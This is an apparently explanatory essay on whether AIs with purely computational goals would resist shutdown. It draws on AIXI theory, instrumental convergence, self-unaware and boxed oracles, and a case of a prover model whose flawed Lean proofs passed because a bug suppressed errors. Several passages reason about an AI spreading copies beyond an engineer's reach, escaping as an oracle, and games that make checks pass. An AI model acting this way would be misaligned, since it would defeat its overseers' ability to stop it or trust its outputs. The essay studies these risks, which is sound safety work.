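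Each hypothesis their agent considers covers both the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs. Applying a mathematical operation called the "bridge transform" to a hypothesis gives, roughly, the computations that the physical universe carries out. The agent's values can then depend on the result.

An agent that doesn't yet know the two-quadrillionth binary digit of pi can ask how the physical world would differ if the digit were 1 instead of 0. If a server is calculating the digit, its memory would end up in a different state, while a rock in the sun would warm up in exactly the same way. Roughly speaking, then, the universe runs the calculation if it contains the server, whether or not it contains the rock.

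The agent's uncertainty about the digit has to be infra-Bayesian. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives every possibility a single probability, while an infra-Bayesian agent can leave some probabilities open and consider a whole set of them together. Kosoy and Appel's theory needs this because with ordinary probabilities the bridge transform gives the useless result that more or less every program is always running. A similar problem arises with a sum like 2 + 2, whose answer the agent already knows, because the agent will always conclude that the universe is running that sum.

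The theory also offers a way to deal with a problem Tegmark raises. He imagines an AI that aims to get as many souls as possible into heaven, then learns that souls do not exist, so its goal no longer means anything. Kosoy and Appel let different hypotheses describe the physical world in different terms. An agent that wants a certain program to run could therefore change its mind about physics and keep its goal, because it can still judge whether the program runs.

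This is close to a formal version of the event reading. If a power cut stops the only machine that would ever run a program, the universe runs less of that program than it otherwise would have. So an agent can coherently care whether a computation is run, and an agent that does has a reason to keep some machine running.

But the theory restricts what an agent can value. Its monotonicity principle means, roughly, that an agent can't consider a world worse just because more computations run in it. The principle allows an agent to want its proof search to run, but it seems to conflict with the preferences of many people, who would rather nobody ran a detailed simulation of a person in agony. In a comment on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* about a year later, Kosoy called this apparent conflict the strongest objection to the theory. Every solution she knew of meant accepting something philosophically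 strange, though the theory was still her best guess.

Monotonicity also makes one approach to shutdown harder. Designers might want an AI to prefer that its own program stop when they ask it to. They couldn't give it that preference directly within this theory, because the AI would have to count the running of a program as bad. They might instead make it value some other computation, such as a program that runs only after a successful shutdown. But monotonicity doesn't force an AI to want to survive, since it allows the AI to be indifferent to its own program.

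### Copies, short jobs and finished jobs

Suppose five unprotected machines work separately on the 100-hour job, each with a 1% risk of shutdown every hour. Each has about a 63% chance of failing. The chance that all five fail is 0.63^5, or about 10%, so there is about a 90% chance that at least one finishes. That is as good as using one protected machine, and it doesn't require any machine to resist anybody.

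Each machine also matters less when others are doing the same job. Protecting a lone machine raises the chance of success by about 53 percentage points, but protecting one of five raises it by only about 9. An AI that cared even slightly about the trouble it caused might decide that 9 points weren't worth it.

Running copies on five machines makes a computation safer only if the risks to the machines are independent. If one engineer can stop all five with a single command, five are no safer than one. An AI that knew this would have a reason to put copies where she couldn't reach them, and Omohundro expects AIs to spread out in this way. Backups that the designers provide could make an AI less likely to resist shutdown, but an AI without backups might try to make its own.

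Omohundro also thinks each copy would usually still want to preserve itself, because it would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. That is plausible for agents that have to use their judgement for years. It is less convincing for computing a digit of pi, because the other machine only has to run a known program to the end and needs no commitment to the goal. Bostrom makes the related point that keeping one's final goals is, in a sense, a more fundamental instrumental goal than survival. An agent doesn't need to survive if something else will carry on its work.

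An AI with a short job has less reason to protect itself. If it still faces the original 1% hourly risk during the 5 hours it spends on protection, a one-hour job has a 99% chance of finishing without protection and a 95% chance with it. Protection improves the odds only when the job takes more than about five and a half hours. Designers could use this by splitting a long calculation into one-hour pieces and giving each piece to a separate AI whose only goal is to finish that piece. This wouldn't help if every AI had the goal of finishing the whole calculation.

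On the event reading, an AI that has finished its job has nothing left to protect, except that it may doubt whether it got the answer right. Bostrom's example of an AI that keeps re-counting its 32 paperclips shows how such doubt could go on forever. But even a very small penalty for each check can stop the checking. Suppose the answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and each check finds 90% of the remaining errors, which the AI can then correct. The first check raises the chance of a right answer by 0.0009, the second by 0.00009 and the third by 0.000009. If the designers subtract 0.00001 from the AI's score for every check, it will make two checks and stop.

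If the Riemann hypothesis has no proof and Minsky's AI searches through possible proofs one after another, it could go on forever. It would always have unfinished work to protect, unless its designers had told it when to stop.

### How much can be predicted without knowing the goal

In the 100-hour calculation, we know the agent's goal. Omohundro and Bostrom also claim more broadly that agents with a wide range of goals would protect themselves. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney asks how much this claim lets us predict about an agent whose final goals we don't know. He avoids assumptions like Benson-Tilsen and Soares's regions and resource rules because he thinks they are too specific to support such a general claim.

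Tarsney's agent makes a series of choices that, along with chance events, lead to a final outcome. At each point, it can bring about any of a set of "lotteries", each of which gives a probability to every outcome. In the simplest sense of power he considers, the agent has more power if it can bring about every lottery it could before and at least one more.

Survival nearly always increases power in this sense. A destroyed agent can do nothing, so it has only one lottery available. A surviving agent can normally get that same lottery by doing nothing, and can usually get others too. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the larger set of lotteries. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

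Tarsney's results depend on excluding systems that give every outcome the same utility. He gives such systems zero probability when he generates goals at random, because he thinks they have, in effect, no final goals and hardly count as agents. But on the simplest abstract reading, an AI with a purely computational goal does give every outcome the same utility. His proof therefore doesn't show that such an AI would protect itself, and it doesn't refute Mennen.

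Agents that care what happens face trade-offs in many choices, and in those cases we may not be able to predict which option an agent will choose from power in Tarsney's sense. He proves this with an example that can be shown with four outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out an outcome of its choice and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each.

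An agent that is happy with all but one of the four outcomes should rule out the bad one, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that wants only one of the four should make that one more likely, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3. We can't rank the two options by power in a way that predicts the agent's choice unless we know something about what it wants.

To keep running, an AI might hide on a small server where nobody will find it, or stay in a large data centre where engineers can help it but can also switch it off. We can't predict which it would choose just from knowing that survival is useful for most goals. If we know that it wants to finish a particular 100-hour job, we can compare its chances of finishing in each place.

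The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical than Tarsney. In *Instrumental Divergence* he finds that agents with randomly selected desires would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and choices that preserve those desires, but he doesn't think such an agent is more likely than not to promote its own survival. Tarsney agrees that nobody had yet given a satisfactory general proof, but thinks his own results support part of the claim. The disagreement matters less for an AI known to want a long computation finished, because protecting the machine is then a way of leaving less to chance.

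Tarsney expects convergence to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome they choose. Most agents that maximise expected utility would be tempted by that much power, unless they already expected a very good result or would lose a lot by trying. He thinks we might learn relatively little from convergence in a world more like today's, where even the most powerful people can't get close to absolute power and trying is dangerous. Minsky's theorem prover might gain a great deal from ruling the world, but an AI with a 100-hour job would gain little that it couldn't get from a reliable machine.

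Tarsney also doesn't claim that the goals of real AIs would be anything like random. An agent's aversion to seeking power might outweigh what it could gain from power. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, we have no reason to think such an aversion is more likely than an attraction to power. The people who train an AI are not in that position, because they can try to give it the aversion.

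## Whether the system would learn that it runs on hardware

An AI that wants a computation carried out has a reason to protect its computer only if its world-model includes the computer. Mennen's AI wouldn't care about the computer even if it knew the computer existed, as long as it kept treating the toy world as a mathematical object. But if the AI discovered that a server was running the toy world, it might start treating the toy world as something on that server, which would give it a reason to keep the server on.

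### An agent outside its own world

Much of the theory starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It doesn't know what produces the percepts, so it considers every computer program that could. Each program *q* gets a weight that depends on its length ℓ(q) in bits:

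weight(q) = 2^(−ℓ(q))

Every extra bit halves the weight, so AIXI starts out favouring simple explanations. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program has a weight of about one millionth. AIXI drops any program whose output disagrees with what it has seen so far. It then compares plans, where a plan fixes what to do after each possible series of percepts, and follows the plan with the highest score:

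score(plan) = Σ weight(q) × (total reward *q* pays an agent that follows the plan)

The sum covers all the programs that AIXI hasn't dropped, and no real machine could finish calculating it. Demski and Garrabrant note that AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment, under some assumptions, but isn't computable itself. Every environment AIXI considers is computable, so none of them can contain a machine that runs AIXI.

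Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic". A dualistic agent exists outside its environment and affects it only through fixed channels. An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it acts on, made of the same kind of parts as everything around it, so it can be damaged or destroyed like any other physical object. It has no sharp boundary where observations come in and actions go out, and it can examine and rebuild itself.

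Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI's policy, its rule for choosing actions, stays the same whatever happens in the environment. This becomes a problem when the agent has a body. Suppose a robot that approximates AIXI finds an anvil on a shelf above its computer. It might accurately predict how the anvil would fall and what would happen to the computer's case. But it models its choices as coming from outside the world, so it might not predict that crushing the computer would end them.

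AI theorists call this the anvil problem. *Epiphenomenal Oracles Ignore Holes in the Box* (SilentCal, 2018) gives the usual conclusion that such an agent will eventually drop an anvil on itself. An AI with the same blind spot wouldn't guard its off switch, and it might also pull out its own power cable to use as wire.

### What death means to AIXI

The anvil problem doesn't mean that AIXI has no way at all to represent its own end. Some of the programs on its list stop producing percepts at some point. No general method can pick these programs out in advance, so AIXI has to keep them, and its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose that the shortfall is the agent's estimate of the chance that it will die at that step:

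L = 1 − Σ P(e | h, a)

Here *h* is the history so far, *a* is the action the agent has just taken, and the sum is over every percept *e* that could come next. If three percepts are possible, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the sum is 0.9 and L is 0.1. "Death" means that no percept arrives, and because AIXI acts only in response to percepts, it never acts again.

Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises reward treats this kind of death exactly like a permanent state in which every reward is 0. Nobody has to program the 0, because a percept that never arrives adds nothing to the agent's total reward. Whether the agent avoids death therefore depends on whether its other rewards are above or below 0.

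For an agent that already knows how its environment works, they prove two results. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death, provided that some other action is worth something. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. An invented example with ten steps left, ignoring any discount for later rewards, shows why:

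| Reward at each step | Value of living for ten steps | Value of dying now | What the agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 | 0 | Living |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| −0.4 | −4 | 0 | Dying |

The last row differs from the first only because the designer has subtracted 1 from every reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where an AI learns from rewards, this shift doesn't change what the agent does, because it lowers the value of every option equally. Here it can change what the agent does, because the value of death stays at 0 while the value of every other option falls.

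On the simplest abstract reading of a purely computational goal, every outcome is equally good. An engineer might try to express that by giving the agent the same reward at every step. A constant reward of 0 makes the agent indifferent to death, but a constant reward of 1 makes it favor as many steps as possible, regardless of what it does in them. An engineer who chose 1 could therefore believe the AI doesn't care what happens when it would in fact resist shutdown.

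Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a safeguard. An agent that preferred death would destroy itself once it was capable enough, before it could make itself more intelligent. They admit that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk. They also warn that their agents are uncomputable, and that the ones people build may behave differently.

AIXI doesn't know its environment in advance, so it has to learn from experience how likely it is to die. Suppose an agent starts out giving equal probability to two worlds that are identical except that in one it faces a 1% chance of shutdown every hour and in the other it faces none. If it is still running after 100 hours, its belief in the risky world has fallen from 50% to about 27%. After 500 hours it is below 1%. This happens even if the risk is real, because only the agent's death would be evidence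 for the risky world, and the agent can't learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying goes to zero in the long run, whatever the true chance is. An agent like this with a very long calculation to finish might devote less and less effort to protecting its machine.

AIXI could still believe that some actions would kill it. In another of their examples, one action is always safe and the other is jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never gets any evidence about jumping and can keep believing that the jump would be fatal. Similarly, AIXI can consider a program in which dropping the anvil stops the percepts, and may give that program enough weight to leave the anvil alone. But it can't confirm this by experience, or work it out from the fact that it runs on the computer under the shelf.

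Hutter has since questioned whether the missing probability means death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he and Cole Wyeth point out that a program might stop making predictions just because it is a poor theory of the world. They think it is equally natural to treat the missing probability as complete ignorance about what comes next, and they know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of death.

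When an agent adds up rewards, the choice between these interpretations needn't affect its behaviour. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the agent gets a reward of 1 at each step if it plays safe, or 2 if it takes an action with a 50% chance of ending everything. The first reward counts for a half, the second for a quarter, and so on. Playing safe is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Taking the risk every time is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so the agent plays safe. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, when utility is a sum of rewards, a method for handling ignorance from the theory of imprecise probability gives the same values as the standard formula. An agent could therefore seem to be avoiding death when it was only being cautious about a gap in its predictions.

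With other utility functions, the two interpretations can give different results. If the shortfall means death, the designers have to assign a utility to each history that ends early. For an AI meant to compute something, they have to decide how much utility an unfinished computation has.

### Agents that predict their own actions

An obvious way to put AIXI inside its world is to have it predict its own actions as well as its percepts, as if the same program produced both. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent "joint AIXI". AI theorists had mostly assumed that it would fail, and Wyeth and Hutter tried to find exactly where.

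In a very simple test environment, the agent outputs a 0 or a 1 and receives the same digit as its reward. A person would spot the rule within a few steps, and ordinary AIXI learns it whatever actions it takes. But at least one series of actions prevents joint AIXI from reliably learning the rule. The probability it gives to the whole series of correct rewards approaches zero as the series gets longer.

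Joint AIXI has this problem because it treats its own actions as evidence about which program is running the universe. A program that has predicted the actions well gains weight, even if it predicts the rewards badly. Ordinary AIXI takes its actions as given and weights programs only by how well they predict the percepts.

This is a worst case. No computer program could generate the harmful series of actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose it. They also show that the problem disappears in deterministic environments if the agent scales up its probabilities so that they always add up to 1. It is not known whether this helps in environments that involve chance. If Martin and colleagues are right that a shortfall in the probabilities represents the agent's death, the scaled-up agent learns the simple rule but can no longer represent its death that way, because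 there is no shortfall.

Other designs go further in making the agent part of its environment. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, gave AIXI and its environments access to the same hypothetical device for answering questions about programs, so that an environment on the agent's list can contain the agent. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this version, but it still needs unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat improvements to itself. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring treated the agent as nothing but a collection of bits in the memory of the program that runs the universe. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem of being embedded, but they aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. They leave aside more radical departures from AIXI, including infra-Bayesian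 physicalism.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that hold beliefs about whole "universes", each of which includes the agent itself. These agents predict what they will do as well as what they will see. The paper is mainly about how such agents could cooperate, but it also suggests the theory as a model of today's AI agents, because the large models behind those agents predict actions and percepts together. The agent is then part of its own world-model, but this doesn't tell us what else the world-model contains. A system might predict its own next move very well without learning that a chip produces it.

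So the theory gives no general answer. AIXI can't locate itself in the world, but the embedded versions can in principle. Nobody could build any of them exactly, whereas Kosoy's objection to Mennen is about systems that people could build.

### How a search for shortcuts could find the computer

Kosoy thinks that AIs that care only about mathematics can't be cleanly separated in practice from AIs that care about the physical world, because of how a powerful optimiser would have to work.

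The AI that designs bridges in a toy world needs simplified models that predict roughly what that world will do, because simulating every particle of steel in every possible bridge would take far too long. Human engineers use such a model when they treat a beam as a line with a certain stiffness. The AI would try many candidate models, test them by running the simulation, and keep those whose predictions came true.

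One candidate description might include the toy world, the computer that runs it, and the physical world around that computer. This candidate is false of Mennen's mathematical object, which has no computer around it. But the AI can't look at the mathematical object directly. It can only run the simulation, and the simulation does run on a computer.

Now suppose there is a leak, meaning some influence between the intended computation and the physical world around the machine. The candidate model that includes the computer might predict that a certain unusual operation will change a number that can't change under the toy world's rules. If the AI tries the operation and the number changes, it will adopt the model that includes the computer, because that model predicted the change and the toy-world model ruled it out.

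By Kosoy's criterion, a toy world is safe if and only if its description is shorter than the description of the physical world and the toy world together. The combined description can be shorter, even though it covers more, because the physical world contains the engineers' program, which contains the toy world's rules. A brief description of our physics, plus the location of the right computer, would specify those rules without listing them separately.

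The bit counts below are invented to show how this could work. In this example, our physics takes 2,000 bits to describe, and pointing to the right part of the right computer takes another 10,000.

| Toy world | Toy world alone | Physical world plus the computer's location | Safe by Kosoy's criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A board game | 300 bits | 12,000 bits | Yes |
| An engineering world with long tables of materials, weather and soils | 50,000 bits | 12,000 bits | No |

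If an AI weighed models as AIXI does, it would start out favouring the board game's own rules by a factor of 2^11,700. In the engineering world, it would start out favouring the physical model by a factor of 2^38,000. This is bad for Mennen's plan, because his toy worlds have to resemble the real one closely. The more real-world detail the engineers put in by hand, the closer they get to the engineering world, where the physical model is favoured.

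Nobody knows the true bit counts, and Kosoy says the criterion seems right to her but offers no proof. It may also favor simple toy worlds too much. If the AI came across a leak by accident and saw something the board game's rules made impossible, it would have to reject those rules, however short they were.

One reply to Kosoy is that designers could fix in advance the kind of model the AI uses, so that it never considers one that includes a computer. She answers that nobody can build a strong and practical AI that way, because finding good solutions within a fixed set of concepts takes too much computing power. In her view, intelligence gets its power from searching through possible models.

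Chess is some evidence against her. Programs that beat every human player work with fixed rules and a fixed board, and learn how promising each position is. Her answer is more convincing for the bridge, where the exact rules are too slow to use, so the AI has to invent its own approximations. Designers could still restrict those approximations to a list that mentions only beams, loads and materials. Neither side offers a measurement of how much performance this would lose.

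Mennen doesn't mind leaks from the computation to the physical world, because the AI has no incentive to use them. Such leaks are everywhere, and a person reading the answer is one example. Leaks from the physical world into the computation would worry him more, since the whole point is to prevent them. He thinks engineers could make hardware as reliable as they liked by putting enough resources into detecting and correcting errors, though he says he isn't an expert.

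This distinction helps his case because, in Kosoy's argument, the AI has to see the result of its test, and a leak that only carries information out can't show it the result. The AI could warm up the whole server room and learn nothing from it, unless the temperature affected a number it could read. But error correction doesn't stop all information about the hardware from getting in. A program that can read a clock can learn how fast its machine is, even if no hardware has failed. The same is true of a program whose result depends on which of two parts finishes first. Designers would have to keep out this timing information as well.

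### The circuit that became a radio

One of Mennen's critics cited a well-known laboratory accident as a sign that information about the outside world would get into toy worlds. *The evolved radio and its implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. The target was 25,000 cycles a second. Engineers normally set the timing with capacitors, but this circuit had to use ten transistors and no capacitors.

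Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes many random designs, scores them, and combines and alters the best ones to produce the next generation. He tested each design as a real circuit rather than in simulation. A computer set the switches on a special circuit board to form the circuit temporarily, then measured its output.

A random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so early attempts that rewarded only oscillation failed. The experimenter then rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get evolution started. Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

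Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They picked up and amplified radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, which were steady enough during the 2 milliseconds of measurement to produce a good score. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very high resistance the circuit needed. The output voltage often rose when someone brought a hand close to one of these circuits.

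Other circuits also depended on equipment in the laboratory. Some of the oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because current was flowing through it.

Mennen and his critic draw opposite lessons from the radio, which was part of what led Mennen to his proposal. He argues that a search that tested its designs only in a computer model would not have found the radio, because the model wouldn't have included signals from nearby computers. (His comment accidentally leaves out the "not", but his reasoning makes the meaning clear.) Bird and Layzell likewise argue that such a result is practically impossible in simulation, because the experimenter decides beforehand what the simulated circuit can respond to. When they simulated one of the successful oscillators, including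 the stray electrical effects they expected in the real circuit, it didn't oscillate.

Mennen seems right about the designs, since a simulated bridge can't use a soldering iron that isn't in the simulation. But Kosoy's objection is about the AI that searches for designs, which runs on a real machine even if everything it designs is simulated. The radio experiment doesn't test that case, because the computer running the evolutionary algorithm did nothing unexpected.

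The radio instead shows that a system can exploit its physical surroundings without learning that they exist. The evolutionary algorithm had no world-model, so nothing in it represented a computer, a radio wave or a laboratory, but its circuits still used all three.

### An oracle that doesn't know it exists

Some researchers want to build this ignorance into the system. SilentCal proposes using the anvil problem as a safety feature. The designers would build an oracle that is certain that its actions cannot affect the world it observes or its own internal state. It would write correct answers because it valued having them in its output, without expecting anyone to read them.

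If this oracle stumbled on a way to take over other computers, and they finished a calculation and sent back the result, it couldn't conclude that it had caused this. SilentCal expects it to decide instead that a physical AI exactly like itself must exist somewhere in the world. It might then do what that AI ought to do to escape, and so escape too. SilentCal thinks the oracle would prefer to leave the work to the other AI, but says this part needs more thought. The idea also fails for any system that tries things at random and repeats whatever works.

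In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed an oracle with no concept of itself, unlike SilentCal's, which has a false belief about itself. Byrnes's oracle would build a detailed model of the world by learning to predict missing data, such as the next words on a web page. His examples included a future descendant of GPT-2, a text-predicting model that OpenAI released that year. To look for a cancer cure, the oracle's operators would have it find the least improbable scenario in which somebody discovers one, and then try the treatment themselves.

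Byrnes imagined the oracle running on a supercomputer in Mexico. It might learn from news stories that a research project was using a supercomputer there, and might even read its own source code. But it would treat the project like any other fact about the world and never conclude "that is me", because, Byrnes argued, no amount of third-person information produces a first-person point of view. He concluded that self-preservation would then be "completely out of the question".

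A commenter objected that evolution has no self-awareness either, but still produces things that survive and spread. Byrnes replied by separating three levels of self-preserving behaviour:

| Level | When the system does something that preserves it | His example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sometimes, but no more often than chance | The self-unaware oracle |
| 2 | By chance at first, then regularly once it has had good results | Bacteria evolving |
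| 3 | Regularly from the start, because of foresight and motivation | Humans and dangerous AIs |

Later in the discussion he conceded that any program might come to repeat accidents that help it, as at level 2, with or without a world-model. He still thought that a program could not plan ahead through the physical world without self-knowledge, and he considered only such planning unusually dangerous.

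His critic answered with an imaginary program whose only aim is to fill memory with 0s. It stumbles on a security flaw that lets it reach more memory, then on the network, and continues by lucky accidents until it has wrecked the internet and done worse. The critic conceded that the story needs a lot of luck. The story shows that level 2 isn't harmless in principle, but people would have many chances to notice and unplug a program that finds each step by accident, and the program wouldn't foresee that they might.

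Another commenter described a route to level 2 that needs no learning inside the system. Suppose several companies run oracles, and some oracles happen to give answers that make people less likely to shut them down. After a few years, a larger share of those oracles than of the others will still be running, even if none of them has learned that it is running. The same would apply to an AI that cared only about digits of pi, if something about its output happened to please its owners.

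The most damaging objection came from a commenter who agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe, but wrote that "we have no idea how to do this". A system that predicts the world can often predict it better if it knows that it is part of the world, so training may reward the knowledge that Byrnes wanted to keep out. The commenter expected two of his three examples, including the descendant of GPT-2, to build models of themselves.

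Byrnes corrected his post in two places as a result. He withdrew his claim that any program that takes an input and computes an output without further contact with the world would be unaware of itself. He also withdrew his claim about an unlimited computer that searches for the best possible predictor of the internet, because the predictor it found could be aware of itself even if the search was not. He still suggested treating the matter like computer security, with a strict separation between the data that make up the world-model and any data about what the program is doing, and he thought this looked feasible. A commenter had raised a different approach, which was to remove every trace of the oracle's own influence on the world from its data, and Byrnes agreed that this would be very challenging.

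### Language models that have read about computers

A language model that has only been through pretraining is the closest thing we have to Byrnes's oracle. It has learned to continue a sailor's diary as readily as an essay by a computer. Its training text still includes a great deal about data centres, chips and language models, and about AIs that resist being switched off. Byrnes allowed for that, provided that none of the text was marked as being about the system trained on it.

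The systems people use today differ greatly from the oracle Byrnes designed. He thought his oracle was incompatible with reinforcement learning, but as Meulemans and colleagues describe, developers now usually follow the first stage of training with reinforcement learning, in which the model acts and gets rewards for the results. Developers also train their assistants to describe themselves as AI models, and often give them written instructions that say which model they are and what tools they can use. An assistant that works on a computer can usually look up what machine it is on. This information connects "a language model is running on this server" to "I am a language model", a connection Byrnes thought a system could not learn from reading, however much it read.

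Kosoy's argument is therefore unnecessary for these systems. Their training data are full of references to computers, so they don't have to discover the idea by searching through models of a toy world. If we gave a current language model a purely computational goal, its world-model would already include power cuts and people who turn machines off. The argument that a system wouldn't learn about its hardware is much stronger for one that has only ever seen a toy world, such as a chess program or Mennen's bridge designer.

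Knowing about the hardware still doesn't give a system a reason to protect it. *Imagine a world where minds run on physics* describes a computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The computer has a complete description of its world, including itself, so it doesn't have the anvil problem. It looks for an action that it can prove will achieve its goal, and it has no urge to survive. If the goal is an empty grid, it finds a way to destroy everything, including itself, and does so. If it needs spare parts, it takes itself apart to get them.

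Researchers could test Kosoy's objection in toy-world systems by planting a leak from the physical world. They could train optimisers of increasing strength on the same toy world, half of them on machines where some harmless physical quantity, such as room temperature, slightly affects a number the optimiser can read. They could then check whether the stronger optimisers begin to use the leak, and whether they do so sooner when the toy world takes longer to describe. If strong optimisers with a fixed list of concepts did as well as the others without ever using the leak, that would be strong evidence against her objection.

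A language model would need a different test, because it can talk about its hardware without using that knowledge in its plans. Researchers could give it a long calculation and a message that server A will shut down at noon. The calculation would be on server A in half the runs and on server B in the other half, and the model could look up which. A model that saved its work early only in the server A runs would be applying a fact about a machine to itself.

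## Why the output is part of the physical world

### From a memory cell to a reader

Suppose a machine has just worked out that a certain binary digit of pi is 0. Its job is over on the event reading, but on the output reading the 0 still has to get from the chip to a disk, a screen or a person, and a physical accident could stop it at any point.

Most computers' main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory has to renew it many times a second, and a power cut soon erases the answer even after the calculation is complete. If the power stays on, the program turns the digit into a character. The usual code for text represents 0 as 00110000 and 1 as 00110001, so one wrong bit is enough to put the wrong digit on the screen. The screen also has to work and somebody has to look at it, and a failure at any of these steps would leave pi itself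 unchanged.

| How far the 0 has got | Goal it has met | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The processor has worked it out | A machine carries out the computation | The power fails before the program saves it |
| A disk holds it | A disk records the result | The disk fails, or someone deletes the file |
| A screen shows it | A screen displays the result | Nobody looks before the screen goes off |
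| A person has seen it | A person sees the result | She misreads it or doesn't believe it |

How long the AI needs its equipment depends on the wording of the goal. If the goal is for a screen to display the digit, the AI has succeeded as soon as the digit appears. If the goal is for a disk to hold the digit permanently, the AI never finishes, because the disk could still fail later. That gives it a lasting reason to protect the disk or make copies.

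If the AI wants a person to read the digit, the person may be the least reliable part of the chain. Suppose the computation, the disk and the screen each work 99% of the time, but the woman who asked for the digit has only an 80% chance of looking at it. The chance that everything works is 0.99³ × 0.8, or about 78%. Perfect hardware would raise this only to 80%, while getting her to look 99% of the time would raise it to 96%. The AI could send her a reminder, or print the answer and have someone leave it on her desk. It might also try to stop anyone from switching off the screen before she comes back, though it would lose that reason to resist shutdown once she had read the answer.

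On the abstract reading, the AI has no reason to care whether the 0 leaves the processor, or even reaches it. But people can still read the answer and act on it, so the AI can greatly change the physical world even if it has no interest in it. Restricting what the answer can contain is one way to limit this effect.

### An oracle that can send one bit

In a short dialogue on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI safety, Alice thinks an AI that only answers questions would be safer than one that acts in the world. Bob asks what happens if its designers get its goal wrong and it starts to pursue something else. He also points out that an AI able to act could protect people from other dangerous AIs, so restricting it gives up part of the benefit.

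Alice first puts the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and a single radio link for its answers. The AI can still send any message it likes, and Bob doubts that we can foresee everything a much cleverer mind might do with that. Alice then runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and withholds all information about its hardware and about people. This limits what the AI knows, but not how much it can send.

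So she cuts the answer to a few bits and controls when they arrive. She would ask which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger from AI, since one bit is enough to answer that. Bob objects that the AI still chooses the bit. If it wants a future that people don't, it can name the policy that leads there, and people will carry it out.

In Alice's last version, people choose a theorem in advance, and the AI may only offer a proof of it from the axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard starting point for most of mathematics. The proof goes into a verifier, which outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't. Thermite, a powder that burns hot enough to melt steel, then destroys the verifier. Bob agrees that this might work.

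The policy answer and the verifier's answer are each a single bit, but the AI has much less control over the verifier's. It can supply or withhold a proof of the theorem if one exists, but otherwise the output is 0 whatever the AI does. People can therefore trust a 1 even from a hostile AI, if the verifier works. They learn very little from a 0, because there may be no proof, or the AI may have failed to find one or decided not to send it.

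Bob then complains that the system is useless. Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, and he asks how that would save the world. Speaking as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he says people there have almost never known exactly which theorem they needed without also knowing whether it was true. He says Alice's box would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but his own ahead by perhaps a week or a month, because most of the work is thinking up the theorems. When Alice proposes letting the AI suggest theorems too, he worries again, because an AI that suggests how to build other AIs has a great deal of influence over them.

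Bob's standard for "useful" is very demanding, since many mathematicians would be delighted by a trustworthy 1 for the Riemann hypothesis, even without an explanation of why it is true. But he seems right about the trade-off. The oracle jimrandomh proposed in 2015 outputs far more than one bit, because it returns a program that its operators then run. That makes it more useful than Alice's box and gives it more ways to affect the world.

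### Accepting a file without a proof

Alice's verifier has to be a program on a real machine. Mathematicians often use Lean, a programming language in which a person or an AI can write a theorem and its proof. A core program called the kernel checks each step. When the kernel accepts a file, that is an event in a computer, from which people infer the mathematical fact that the theorem has a proof. This inference is reasonable only if the kernel is sound and the software around it reports the result correctly.

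Even an honest report can mislead someone who doesn't know how Lean works. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing part of a proof and still accepts the file, normally with a warning. *Using Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, a 2026 case study, therefore warns that successful compilation is not enough evidence of a finished proof.

A theorem-proving model has got past these safeguards without proving anything. In May 2025 a user reported in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* that three solutions by DeepSeek's model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 were wrong although they appeared to pass. All three used a command that makes Lean search its library for a fact that would complete the current step. Because of a bug, a certain kind of error made this command suppress every warning and error message. Lean had never added the theorem to its store of proved results,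 and the user pointed out that DeepSeek would have caught the problem by checking for it there.

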